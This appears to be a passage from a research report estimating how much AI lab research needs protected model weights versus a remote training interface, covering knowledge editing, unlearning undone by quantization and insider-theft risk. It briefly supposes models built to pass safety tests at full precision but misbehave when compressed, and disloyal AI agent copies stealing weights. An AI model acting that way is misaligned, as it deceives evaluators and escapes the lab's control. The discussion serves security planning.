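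Yang and colleagues instead let the edited model write freely, as it would in real use. They used six methods to correct Llama 2 7B's wrong answers to questions, one at a time. The edits worked 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% under the usual test. When they applied 1,000 edits in sequence, the success rate fell to about 10%. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports a similarly wide gap between two ways of scoring the editing method MEND. After 1,000 edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 51.5% of cases, but wrote the new answer without the old one in only 1.8%.

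Simple fine-tuning was about as good as ROME. When the models wrote freely, fine-tuning corrected 61% of Llama 2 7B's answers and ROME corrected 59%. The two methods were almost level on Mistral 7B, but ROME was ahead on Llama 3 8B, with 69% to 56%. The fine-tuning changed the model's own weights, so the comparison with adapter training isn't exact. Still, the results suggest that an interface user who only wants to correct a few facts loses little by training on them.

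An edited model can also give the new answer to the original question but wrongly repeat it when the question is negated. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine editing methods, mostly MEMIT and its successors. In one example, an edit changed an actress's mother tongue from French to English. Given the start of a sentence saying what her mother tongue is not, the edited model still continued with "English". On three of four datasets, edited versions of Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 52% to 89% of negated prompts.

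The figure on the fourth dataset was only 4% to 8%, so Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as a total collapse of all nine methods on all four datasets. Models of this size may also handle negation badly without any editing. Stronger evidence comes from another test, in which they asked edited versions of Qwen2.5 7B whether the new fact was true or false. On a dataset where MEMIT's edits had produced the right words 93% of the time, the model answered "true" only 37% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model seems to have treated most of the new facts as false.

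Models also reason poorly with edited facts. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of direct questions correctly after ROME edits, but only 12.5% of questions that combined the new fact with others. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports the same weakness for ROME, MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that writes out its reasoning often returns to the outdated fact, even when the edit corrected its next-token prediction.

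*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests that ROME and MEMIT work by making the model attend too much to the edited subject, which keeps the original fact from surfacing but doesn't remove it. If a lab tries to edit dangerous knowledge out of a model this way, someone may still be able to recover it. In November 2026, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* still listed "superficial editing" among the field's open problems.

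For now, a lab that doesn't let its researchers run ROME on a protected model loses little practical ability to correct facts. The loss to research is greater, since ROME began as a way to test where a model stores facts. Once somebody has installed an edit on the server, however, other researchers can run all of the behavioural tests above through the interface, because those tests need only text and logprobs.

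### Forgotten knowledge that returns after rounding

Unlearning is the attempt to remove a whole body of knowledge from a trained model, such as a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. Unlike ROME, the common methods train the model. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the text the model should forget. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of that text relative to the original model, and stops lowering it once it is low enough. Researchers usually add a second loss to protect the rest of the model's knowledge.

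An interface user can do most of this with an adapter, because the losses depend on logprobs. But one popular protective loss compares the model's full next-token distribution with the original model's, and a Tinker user would have to estimate this loss from a limited set of tokens. The greater difficulty comes afterwards, when engineers quantize the model for use.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used several methods to make models forget the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles. They then rounded the weights and tested the models again. In one test, the model received the start of a passage and had to continue it. The table gives the similarity between its continuation and the real text of the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

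| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, protected by further training on the text to keep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, protected by comparison with the original | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, protected by further training on the text to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, protected by comparison with the original | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
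| Trained again without the novels | 14.3 | Not given | 13.6 |

Across both datasets, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The last row is the control. Rounding can't give a model text that it never learned, so the unlearned models must still have held the novels in some form. Two advanced methods, GPTQ and AWQ, gave much the same results as simple rounding on the news articles.

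Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the weight changes. Unlearning uses very small learning rates to avoid damaging the model, so each weight moves only slightly. If the largest weight in a group is 200, 4-bit rounding uses steps of 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. At 8 bits, the steps are only about 1.6. A weight that moves from 3 to 5 therefore rounds to the same 4-bit value but to a different 8-bit value. *QUAIL* (2026) also argues that changes smaller than half a step will often disappear.

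This explanation is probably incomplete, because a small change is enough to push a weight over a boundary if it starts close to one. If the weights lie evenly across the intervals, a change of a tenth of a step pushes about one weight in ten over a boundary, and that weight then moves by a whole step. Over many weights, rounding roughly preserves the average change but adds a lot of noise.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain the noise's effect better in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They found that unlearning leaves the model's weights in a narrow region where a small disturbance in almost any direction quickly undoes the forgetting but has much less effect on the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

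To widen that region, they simulated rounding on the most sensitive rows of the matrices during unlearning, and trained only the layers most closely connected with the forgotten text. On the news articles, one 4-bit model's continuation score fell from 33.8 to 22.2, close to the 18.5 of a 4-bit model trained without the articles. But its score on knowledge it should have kept also fell, from 45.8 to 38.9. Zhang and colleagues had earlier tried a larger learning rate on selected parts of the model. This reduced the recovery of the novels, but in one case lowered a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2.

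Wang and colleagues report that the average share of knowledge retained on the news articles rose from 13% to 54% after 4-bit rounding. The baseline scores in their table match those of Zhang and colleagues to the last decimal place, so this isn't independent confirmation of the earlier study.

Other teams got different results. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, used the same benchmark, but their full-weight models mostly remembered less after 4-bit rounding. The model that had forgotten the novels by gradient ascent, protected by comparison with the original, scored 0 for continuation before and after rounding. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the corresponding model's score rose from 13.0 to 75.6. The two teams may have used different settings, but the contrast shows that rounding doesn't always bring back what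 a model has forgotten.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) covers far more models, about 400 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama that had unlearned facts about fictional authors. The team chose models trained at a low learning rate because rounding should do the most harm there. After 4-bit rounding, the models' answers did not generally move back towards the unlearned ones. Tests of whether a text had been in the training data were much less stable. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tested 150 unlearned models, and on some measures many of them seemed to retain less knowledge after rounding.

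Newer unlearning methods may prevent quantization from restoring forgotten knowledge. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that memorization stayed low at 4 bits on both the novels and the news. *KUDA* (2026) reports that hazardous knowledge did not consistently return at 4 or 8 bits. So quantization restores forgotten knowledge in some models but not others, and a lab can't tell which kind it has by testing only at full precision.

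Adapters may be a good way to do this work. Abitante and colleagues trained adapters to forget, merged them into the base model and then rounded the result. An adapter tolerates a much higher learning rate, so the changes are larger. In one test, they used NPO to make the model forget the novels, with further training on the text it should keep. After 4-bit rounding, the adapter-trained model's continuation score went from 22.7 to 20.3, and its retained-knowledge score from 59.7 to 58.1. With full-weight training, the retained-knowledge score fell by about ten points in the same test. An interface user could run the training, but would need the operator to merge and round the model.

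### Refusals and general reliability

Other safety training could be vulnerable in the same way. Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. If this leaves the model in a similarly narrow region, rounding could weaken the refusals. A disloyal researcher might also try to produce a model that passes safety tests at 16 bits but misbehaves at 4. The studies of unlearning don't show that either would happen, but they are a good reason to repeat safety tests on the compressed model.

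Rounding also makes models less reliable on harmless material. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of retained knowledge, before any unlearning, 4-bit rounding cut the score of the model trained on the novels from 66.9 to 50.5, and that of the model trained on news from 55.2 to 48.2. Rounding to 8 bits cut the scores by about one point. Rounding changed four unlearned models' scores on a truthfulness test only slightly, from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.2. The team also used MMLU, but the original model scored only 28.7 on it, close to the 25 expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

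Researchers know less about how pruning affects safety than the compression figures might suggest. SparseGPT removed 50% to 60% of the weights from the largest models with little increase in perplexity. But perplexity is an average over ordinary text, which contains few refusals, so a pruned model could stop refusing many harmful requests with almost no change in perplexity. Testing for this requires giving the model harmful requests, which an interface user can do once the operator puts the pruned model on the server.

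### Why quantization may need the final model

Redwood Research was right to be unsure whether proxy models are good enough for quantization research. Quantization results depend on the actual values of the weights, unlike the timings that performance engineers need.

A single large weight can make rounding coarser for the other weights in its group. Suppose 4-bit rounding divides the range from zero to the largest weight in a group into eight steps. If the largest weight is 0.08, the steps are 0.01. If one weight in the group grows to 0.8, the steps become 0.1, and every weight smaller than 0.05 rounds to zero. An early checkpoint might not have that large weight yet. Frantar and Alistarh note that very large language models also have a few unusually sensitive inputs, which make some columns much more important than others.

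A small proxy model can make a method look worse or better than it is on large models. Larger models in the OPT family lost less accuracy than smaller ones at the same level of pruning, so a small proxy would have made the pruning method look worse. During the development of GPTQ, a small proxy would have hidden a problem. Rounding errors built up in the repeated updates to the inverse matrix and could ruin a layer completely. Adding a small constant to the diagonal seemed to prevent this in smaller models, but in models with more than a few billion parameters, at least a few layers almost always failed, and Frantar and colleagues had to reorganize the calculation.

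A simple baseline's ranking can also change with model size. Pruning the smallest weights without compensation is a common method for small networks, but on the 175-billion-parameter OPT model it preserved accuracy only up to 10% pruning, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30%. Researchers needed a large model to discover this, though an openly available one would have been enough.

Unlearning is another reason to use the final model rather than its last major checkpoint. The harm from rounding may come from a short stage of training at the very end, and a proxy that hasn't been through that stage wouldn't show it.

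| Work on quantization | Suitable model | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Design a number format or rounding method | Open models of several sizes | Full access to those models |
| Make the rounded model run fast | An early checkpoint with the same architecture | The checkpoint's weights |
| Round the deployed model | The final model | A tested program that runs beside the weights |
| Test refusals, unlearning and general ability | The final model, before and after rounding | Text and logprobs |
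| Find out why one layer failed | The final model, if no proxy shows the fault | Activations and weights |

Most of this work can therefore be done without giving many people the protected weights. GPTQ is a fixed procedure, so the operator could run it as a server-side job and offer the 16-bit and 4-bit versions as two base models. Researchers could compare them and train an adapter to repair the damage in the 4-bit version. The last row is the exception, because a researcher who can only read the output will notice that the rounded model is worse but may not be able to tell which of its layers is responsible.

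### Training in low precision

In everything so far, the model finished its training before the rounding began. In quantization-aware training, the model practises with rounded weights and can adjust to them. The computer keeps an accurate copy of $W$, but uses the rounded version $Q(W)$ to compute the output and the loss:

$$y = Q(W)x, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q(W)}$$

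The second formula is an approximation that deliberately ignores the rounding. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient would nearly always be zero and the model would learn nothing. Wang and colleagues' remedy for unlearning is a narrow version of this method that uses rounded weights only for the sensitive rows and only for the loss on the text to forget.

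Developers can also do the training arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, including the arithmetic for the gradients. Two of the main formats are INT4, which has evenly spaced values, and NVIDIA's NVFP4, whose values are closer together near zero. Before scaling, NVFP4 can represent 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale, so the average is about 4.5 bits per number. At that average, the weights of a 975-billion-parameter model like Inkling take up about 0.55 terabytes, compared with 1.95 terabytes at 16 bits.

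Rounding errors differ between NVFP4 and INT4. Suppose that the largest number in a block is 6 and that INT4 has steps of 0.75. The number 0.3 becomes 0.5 in NVFP4 and 0 in INT4, so NVFP4 is closer. But 5.2 becomes 6 in NVFP4 and 5.25 in INT4, so INT4 is much closer. Which format is better depends on how a model's numbers are distributed, and gradients may be distributed differently from weights.

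Training is more sensitive to rounding than ordinary use because it adds up many small changes. Even bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can lose them. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If an optimizer changes a weight of 0.02 by 0.00001, the result rounds back to 0.02, and a thousand such updates would leave the weight unchanged. Developers can avoid this by applying the updates to a more precise copy of the weights. They can also round at random, so that a change one-tenth the size of the gap between values has a one-in-ten chance of moving the weight to the next value, which makes the updates correct on average.

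Tinker users can't study any of these choices in the base model, because the operator decides which number format the server uses. An extension that allowed full-weight training would also have to let researchers choose the format of the weights, activations and gradients. It could offer a menu of tested formats, but a new format needs new low-level software, which somebody has to write and debug alongside the numerics.

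As with new optimizers, small models and the early part of a full-size run are enough for most of this work. Researchers can use them to compare formats, measure how much higher the loss is than in a 16-bit run, and find which layers need more accurate arithmetic. But a larger model may contain more extreme values, and a longer run has more time to accumulate errors, so some faults may appear only near the end of the largest runs.

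### Different formats for training and serving

A lab may train a model in one format and generate text with it in another, because saving compute on generation matters most when a model has to write millions of answers. In reinforcement learning, this widens the gap between the probabilities computed by the copy that generates answers and those computed by the copy being trained. If the 4-bit copy generates a token with probability 0.27 and the 16-bit copy in training gives it 0.30, Tinker's `importance_sampling` loss multiplies the token's advantage by 0.30/0.27, or about 1.11.

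Small differences in logprobs add up over a long answer. If the two copies' logprobs differ by 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 500-token answer differ by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. The loss corrects each token separately, which avoids using this large factor but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected.

Researchers can study this mismatch through an interface without seeing the weights. A user's program receives logprobs from both copies, so it can compare them token by token, drop the tokens with the largest disagreement, or try a different correction in a custom loss. To learn how the mismatch depends on the number format, researchers would need the operator to offer several formats for sampling. To remove the cause of the mismatch, someone may have to inspect the copies' internal computations. DeepSeek, for example, discovered that the two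 copies were sending tokens to different experts, which the logprobs don't show.

The effect of quantization also depends on how the operator serves the finished adapter. If the adapter stays separate, the server can round the base model's weights and keep the adapter's small correction at 16 bits. If the operator merges the two before rounding, the correction is rounded as coarsely as the base weights. The two versions may behave differently even though they come from the same training run, so test results for one may not apply to the other.

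## Estimating how much frontier research is left out

A lab that wants to know how much of its research needs protected weights must first decide how to measure it. It could measure by projects, people, compute or the importance of the results, and each would give a different answer.

### What to count

Most of the evidence is about projects, because researchers publish papers and other people can sort them. For security, though, it matters more how many people and AI agents can read the protected weights at any one time. If each person has the same small chance $q$ of being willing to steal the weights, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ people would do it is

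$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, this comes to 63% for 1,000 people, 10% for 100 and 1% for 10.

For a given set of projects, the number of people who need access to the weights depends on how the lab assigns the work. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers who each work on four projects a year, and 10% of projects need the weights. If specialists do all of those projects, about 100 people need access. If the lab assigns projects at random, $1-0.9^4$, or 34%, of researchers need access at some point in the year. About 340 people will then have access by the end of the year, unless the lab withdraws permissions when projects end.

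Compute is a poor guide to how exposed model weights are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in the AI industry, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and running models for users. It puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on running models. The machines that serve users have to hold the weights, but few employees need to read them there. Measuring exposure by compute would therefore make these machines look like the main problem, even though they are fairly easy to protect.

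How much a lab loses because of the boundary depends on how important the excluded research is, which nobody can measure in advance. One discovery like the transformer can outweigh years of ordinary improvements to architecture, and a single study that exposed a deceptive model might matter more than a hundred other studies.

### Redwood's estimate

In October 2025, Redwood Research thought it plausible that "the majority, perhaps the vast majority" of machine learning work inside AI companies could be done without access to powerful models' weights. It expected research on model internals to be the main exception.

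Redwood's estimate includes research on pretraining and optimizers, most of which doesn't fit an interface like Tinker but can use small models or early checkpoints. It therefore doesn't measure how much work such an interface can carry. If 40% of a lab's researchers worked through the interface, 50% worked on small models and 10% had direct access to the protected weights, the estimate would be right even though most researchers weren't using the interface.

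The estimate assumes that researchers will be willing to use the interface. As evidence, Redwood cites researchers' delight at no longer having to run models themselves once labs offered central servers for it. Earlier training services were too rigid to become similarly popular, but Redwood thought Tinker's calls were flexible enough to change that. The estimate also assumes that small models and early checkpoints are good enough for the work that moves to them. This second assumption is weaker, because a proxy model can give a wrong answer without any sign of a problem.

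Redwood's remark that 10% of researchers might still need the weights was an illustration rather than a forecast, and Redwood didn't count projects or staff. The illustration is sound, because in the calculation above, cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 100 lowers the chance that at least one of them is a thief from 63% to 10%. Redwood was also unsure whether the extra network calls would waste more compute than users save by sharing one base model.

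The definition of a dangerous model will also need updating. Redwood set the threshold at models more capable than those available in October 2025, so it covered no available model at the time but covers every stronger model since. If a lab kept that threshold, more and more of its everyday work would involve models above it. The lab could reasonably raise the threshold as the best downloadable models improve, because a thief gains little from stealing a model no better than one anyone can download.

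### Counts of safety papers

Bucknall and Trager recorded how researchers got access to the models studied in 66 safety papers. They began with papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, then added relevant papers that cited those. They finished collecting papers in April 2023.

| Research area | Model built by the researchers' own organization | Interface only | Open model | Mixture | Total |
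|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

Only six papers relied on an interface alone. Of the 37 papers written entirely by company researchers, 26 used the company's own models and one used an interface. The table records the access researchers had, which may be much more than they needed, so it doesn't show that interfaces can carry only about a tenth of safety research.

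None of the 19 alignment papers relied on a training interface, and almost three-quarters involved fine-tuning. Many of these projects could probably run on Tinker today, because it supports the custom losses and reinforcement learning that commercial interfaces lacked at the time. Researchers at a lab also had little reason to use an interface when they could load the model directly.

The table can also make the need for access look smaller than it is. Bucknall and Trager interviewed twelve researchers, all of them mainly academics, and seven said the available access had determined which projects they pursued. One said their lab had settled for other projects to avoid the limits on access. Projects abandoned this way produce no papers, so a count of papers leaves them out. This is less of a problem for research at AI companies, whose staff had the weights.

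The 25 interpretability papers show that researchers need access to model internals, but not that they need protected weights. One interviewee said that at the current level of understanding "you'd need everything", including full access to the model's code. But nine of the 25 papers used only open models. Another 14 used models built by the researchers' own organizations, a category that includes toy models, whose weights can be shared without risk.

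*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found that 37.6% of papers across all subjects analysed model internals, almost the same share as the 25 in 66 from 2023. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The study examined whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. Interpretability accounted for 34.9% of the safety papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for 19.3% and alignment training for 18.2%.

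The sample doesn't represent labs' work well. It covers only the conferences' main programmes, not preprints, workshop papers or company reports. Silva and Oduro counted interpretability as safety research even when it used toy models, which raises interpretability's share. They also found that the field has been shifting from understanding models to attacking and constraining them, so the share of work on internals may now be below the six-year average. Control of untrusted models, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together accounted for 28 papers. Those subjects are prominent in labs' own safety policies, so they probably take up a larger share of the labs' effort.

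The best count of the labs' own published work is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). The three, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, putting each in the one category that suited it best. Better use of human feedback had 31 papers, mechanistic interpretability 19, robustness 10 and safety evaluations 9. The other 11 covered subjects such as honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

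Most of the human-feedback work can be done through an adapter-based interface because it works with text and scores. This work includes training on people's preferences, using one model to grade another, and having two models debate in front of a human judge. The robustness papers are harder to classify. Some robustness research needs only sampling and fine-tuning, but Bucknall and Trager found that robustness research also depends on gradients, which researchers can use to search for inputs that make a model fail.

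Interpretability makes up 24% of Delaney and colleagues' sample, but its share of all the labs' safety research may be lower, because labs have more reason to keep some other work private. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish. A paper on robustness, however, can help attackers get around a defence, and a method that makes a model both safer and more useful can help competitors.

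The share may also be too low. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post that shared the study, interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy said the dataset was missing about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability work from the period. In the extreme case where all 19 interpretability papers came from DeepMind and another 19 were missing, the share would be 38 of 99, or 38%. Papers in other categories may be missing too, which would lower the share.

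| Sample | Period | Papers | Share on internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Trager | 2020 to April 2023 | 66 | 38% |
| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 | 24% |
| Silva and Oduro | 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 | 37.6% |

The samples overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Counting papers also gives the same weight to one that took two people a month as to one that took twenty people a year. The samples exclude failed projects and engineering that never becomes a paper. The mix of subjects has also changed. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling untrusted AIs or on interactions between AI systems. OpenAI's 2026 work on monitoring models' written reasoning would not have fit the larger categories in their study, and much research of this kind uses text rather than activations.

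### What labs spend on experiments

Nobody has published a comparable count for capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable or cheaper to run. Labs keep much of this work secret. The nearest substitute is an estimate of how labs divide their spending on research computing.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. A final training run is the one that produces a released model. To estimate its cost, Denain and Wu divided the number of arithmetic operations by the number a processor can do in an hour, and multiplied by the rental price:

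$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per hour}$$

Utilization is the fraction of a processor's peak speed that a run achieves. The H800 processor has a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. At 25% utilization and a price of $2.25 per processor-hour, a run of $10^{25}$ operations takes about 11 million processor-hours and costs about $25 million.

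| Company | Spending on research computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The figures for the Chinese companies are rough. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without that family of models the company's share would be about 12%. The percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave processors idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

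The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas before a final run, and models that the companies never released. An interface can carry the generation of synthetic data, which only requires sampling. It can't carry pretraining experiments, but many of those produce small models that a lab doesn't need to protect. Epoch AI's definition of a final run also leaves out "derisking runs", which a company does to prepare for the final one. The largest of these could produce models worth stealing, but Denain and Wu don't separate these runs from the small experiments.

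Their figures show that most research spending goes to work other than making the final model. They don't include how much of that spending involves models strong enough to need protection, or how many people do each kind of work, so they neither confirm nor contradict Redwood's estimate. A final run needs far more processors per person than a small experiment, so final runs probably account for a smaller share of researchers than of spending.

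### A range for safety research

Paper counts and a few guesses are enough for a rough range. Let $i$ be the share of safety projects that study internals, and $g$ the share of the other projects that need something else the interface lacks, such as gradients or full-weight training. The share that the interface leaves out is

$$L = i + (1-i)\,g$$

Some of those projects can use a proxy model. If a fraction $p$ of the internals projects and a fraction $s$ of the others need the protected model itself, the share that needs its weights is

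$$N = i\,p + (1-i)\,g\,s$$

| Assumption | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i$, projects that study internals | 24% | 38% | The three samples of papers |
| $g$, other projects that don't fit | 5% | 20% | Guess |
| $p$, internals projects that need the protected model | 20% | 60% | Guess |
| $s$, the other misfits that need the protected model | 10% | 30% | Guess |
| **$L$, left out of the interface** | **28%** | **50%** | |
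| **$N$, needs the protected weights** | **5%** | **27%** | |

These figures are for the interface as it stands, without new calls or server-side jobs.

The low value of $p$ reflects how much interpretability research develops methods rather than investigating a particular model. Delaney and colleagues note that improving methods doesn't require the largest models, and much recent work used open ones. The high value allows for methods such as circuit tracing and probes, which researchers now use on full-size models to study why a particular model behaves as it does.

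The guess about proxies affects the answer more than the paper counts do. Moving $i$ from its lowest value to its highest adds about 5 percentage points to $N$ when $p$ is 40%, while moving $p$ from its lowest to its highest adds about 12 when $i$ is 31%. Counting more papers would therefore narrow the range only a little. It would help more to check, for a few dozen recent internals projects at a lab, whether last year's model would have given the same result.

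A middle case, with $i$ at 31%, $g$ at 10%, $p$ at 40% and $s$ at 20%, gives an estimate of about 14% of safety projects.

### A range for capabilities research

For capabilities research, even the split between kinds of work is a guess. The table separates three kinds and gives a favourable and an unfavourable case for each. "Post-training" here includes reinforcement learning, training environments, fine-tuning data and tests of the resulting models. Pretraining includes data, architecture and optimizers.

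| Kind of work | Share of researchers, favourable case | Of these, need protected weights | Share of researchers, unfavourable case | Of these, need protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 60% | 1% | 40% | 5% |
| Pretraining | 25% | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Performance engineering and quantization | 15% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| **All** | **100%** | **2.6%** | **100%** | **16.5%** |

In the favourable case, for example, the total is 0.6 + 1.25 + 0.75, or 2.6%.

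The compute figures, which put final runs at 10% to 23% of research spending, help a little with the pretraining row. The unfavourable case assigns nearly that share of pretraining researchers to final runs, to allow for derisking runs and for people who have to diagnose faults late in a run. The favourable case assumes a small team does this work for everyone else. In the last row, the high figure assumes a lab lets many engineers examine the final model for quantization research instead of running a tested program for them.

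The share of capabilities research that the interface can't carry is much larger than the share that needs protected weights. Between 40% and 60% of the researchers in the table work on pretraining or performance engineering, and the interface can't carry either. If it also can't carry 5% to 20% of post-training work, because that work needs full-weight training or another feature the interface lacks, the total left out is 43% to 68%.

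A lab can combine the two ranges if it knows what share of its researchers work on safety. Suppose the share is 10% and specialist teams do the work, so that shares of projects are close to shares of people. Then 3% to 18% of all researchers need protected weights, and the interface leaves out 41% to 66% of the research.

On these assumptions, Redwood's claim of a "majority" holds, since at least 82% of researchers can do without the protected weights even in the unfavourable case. "Vast majority" fairly describes the favourable case. But a lab shouldn't expect most of its research to move onto a Tinker-like service. It would need good arrangements for small models and early checkpoints as well, because perhaps half of its researchers would depend on them.

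### When AI agents do the research

All of these ranges describe a lab whose researchers are mostly people, which AI companies intend to change. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic presents "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as its core business plan in its filing for a stock market listing, and says it would lose to rivals if it failed to do this. Redwood said it didn't know how the share of work that needs protected weights would change as research labour grew.

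Even if the share of researchers who need the weights stays the same, the number with access could become very large. If 10% of 1,000 human researchers need the weights, 100 people have access. If the lab adds 9,000 agents that do the same mix of work, 1,000 people and agents have access. To get back to 100, the lab would have to reduce the share to 1%.

The calculation of the chance of a thief assumes that each person decides independently, but a thousand copies of the same model are likely to have the same goals and weaknesses. If the model is disloyal, giving access to 100 copies may be as likely to include a disloyal one as giving it to 1,000. Restricting access still helps, because the lab has fewer actions to watch.

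The mix of research may also shift. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research computing would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, but a lab can add agents faster than that. If research labour grows tenfold while computing grows fourfold, each researcher has 60% less computing. Redwood expects automation to push more labour into making computation efficient, which means more performance engineering. Scarce compute should also favour small experiments. Both kinds of work fall outside the interface, but neither usually needs protected weights, so the interface could leave out a larger share of research even as the share that needs the weights falls.

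Interpretability could instead raise the share of safety projects that need protected weights. Much of it, such as comparing layers, naming features and following up clues, takes more patience than compute, and cheap agents could do much more of it on a lab's newest model. If internals work grew from 31% to 50% of safety projects in the middle case above, the share that needs protected weights would rise from 14% to 21%.

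One practical advantage of agents is that a lab can start one for a single task and end its access an hour later. A person who loses access between projects may complain, and a manager may find it easier to leave the permission in place. If 1,000 agent tasks a day need the weights and each lasts an hour, about 42 agents have access at any moment on average. A lab can feasibly monitor that many, provided that no agent can copy the weights during its hour.

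## Extending the interface without exposing the weights

Adding operations to the interface lets a lab reduce the number of people and AI agents who need access to its protected weights. Every addition gives a disloyal user something new to exploit, so the lab must weigh the research each one allows against what users could learn or damage through it. Additions are easiest to judge when they change what happens on the server but still return only text, logprobs and losses.

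### Full-weight training

Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for its customers, offers full-weight training through nearly the same calls as Tinker. In an early preview, users selected it by setting the adapter's rank to 0. The user's program sends the same batches and optimizer settings as for an adapter. The server updates every weight and returns logprobs, metrics and generated text. Custom losses need no changes, because the user's machine still computes them from logprobs.

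When users train all the weights, the main burden on the operator is memory. Suppose a training server stores 16 bytes for every trained parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for AdamW's two running averages. For Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, that comes to 15.6 terabytes per user, which would fill 195 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A rank-32 adapter of about 15 billion parameters needs 0.24 terabytes. Ten users who train adapters can share one 16-bit copy of the base model, so they need about 4.4 terabytes in total, compared with 156 terabytes for ten users who train all the weights.

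Full-weight training also prevents shared batching, because each user trains a different copy of the base weights. Fireworks AI, for example, trains adapters on shared machines and charges by the token, but full-weight training needs dedicated machines, which it bills by the processor-hour. A lab would probably have to ration full-weight training.

In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate answers also need the new weights after each update. Fireworks AI sends them only the compressed difference between the old and new weights, which cuts the traffic up to tenfold. For Inkling, that would still be about 0.2 terabytes per update, though it would all stay inside the operator's network.

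The main security problem is that a checkpoint from full-weight training, unlike an adapter, is a complete model. The server should return the checkpoint's name and never offer the file for download. Researchers who want to know how training changed the weights can ask for one number per matrix, giving the size of its change.

With this extension, the interface could carry the reward-seeking experiments on OpenAI's o3 checkpoints, supervised studies too large for an adapter, and unlearning experiments that train every weight. The operator can also supply remedies that users couldn't build themselves. For example, Fireworks AI, like DeepSeek, makes a model use the same experts in training as in sampling. If a lab let its researchers switch this off, they could measure how much it matters.

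### A list of approved optimizers

The user's program switches optimizers by sending the new optimizer's name and a few settings. The server then runs code that the operator has already reviewed and returns a message when the step is done. Tinker offers two optimizers this way, AdamW and Dimuon.

A longer list of optimizers would let researchers compare known optimizers on adapters. If the interface also offered full-weight training, they could find the best optimizer for fine-tuning a protected model that was trained with Muon. Running these optimizers would place modest demands on the server. Muon keeps one running total per weight where AdamW keeps two averages, so it would save about 3.9 of the 15.6 terabytes in the Inkling example, although the server would have to gather whole matrices at each step. Users who train adapters could still share a base model, because each user's optimizer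 changes only that user's adapter.

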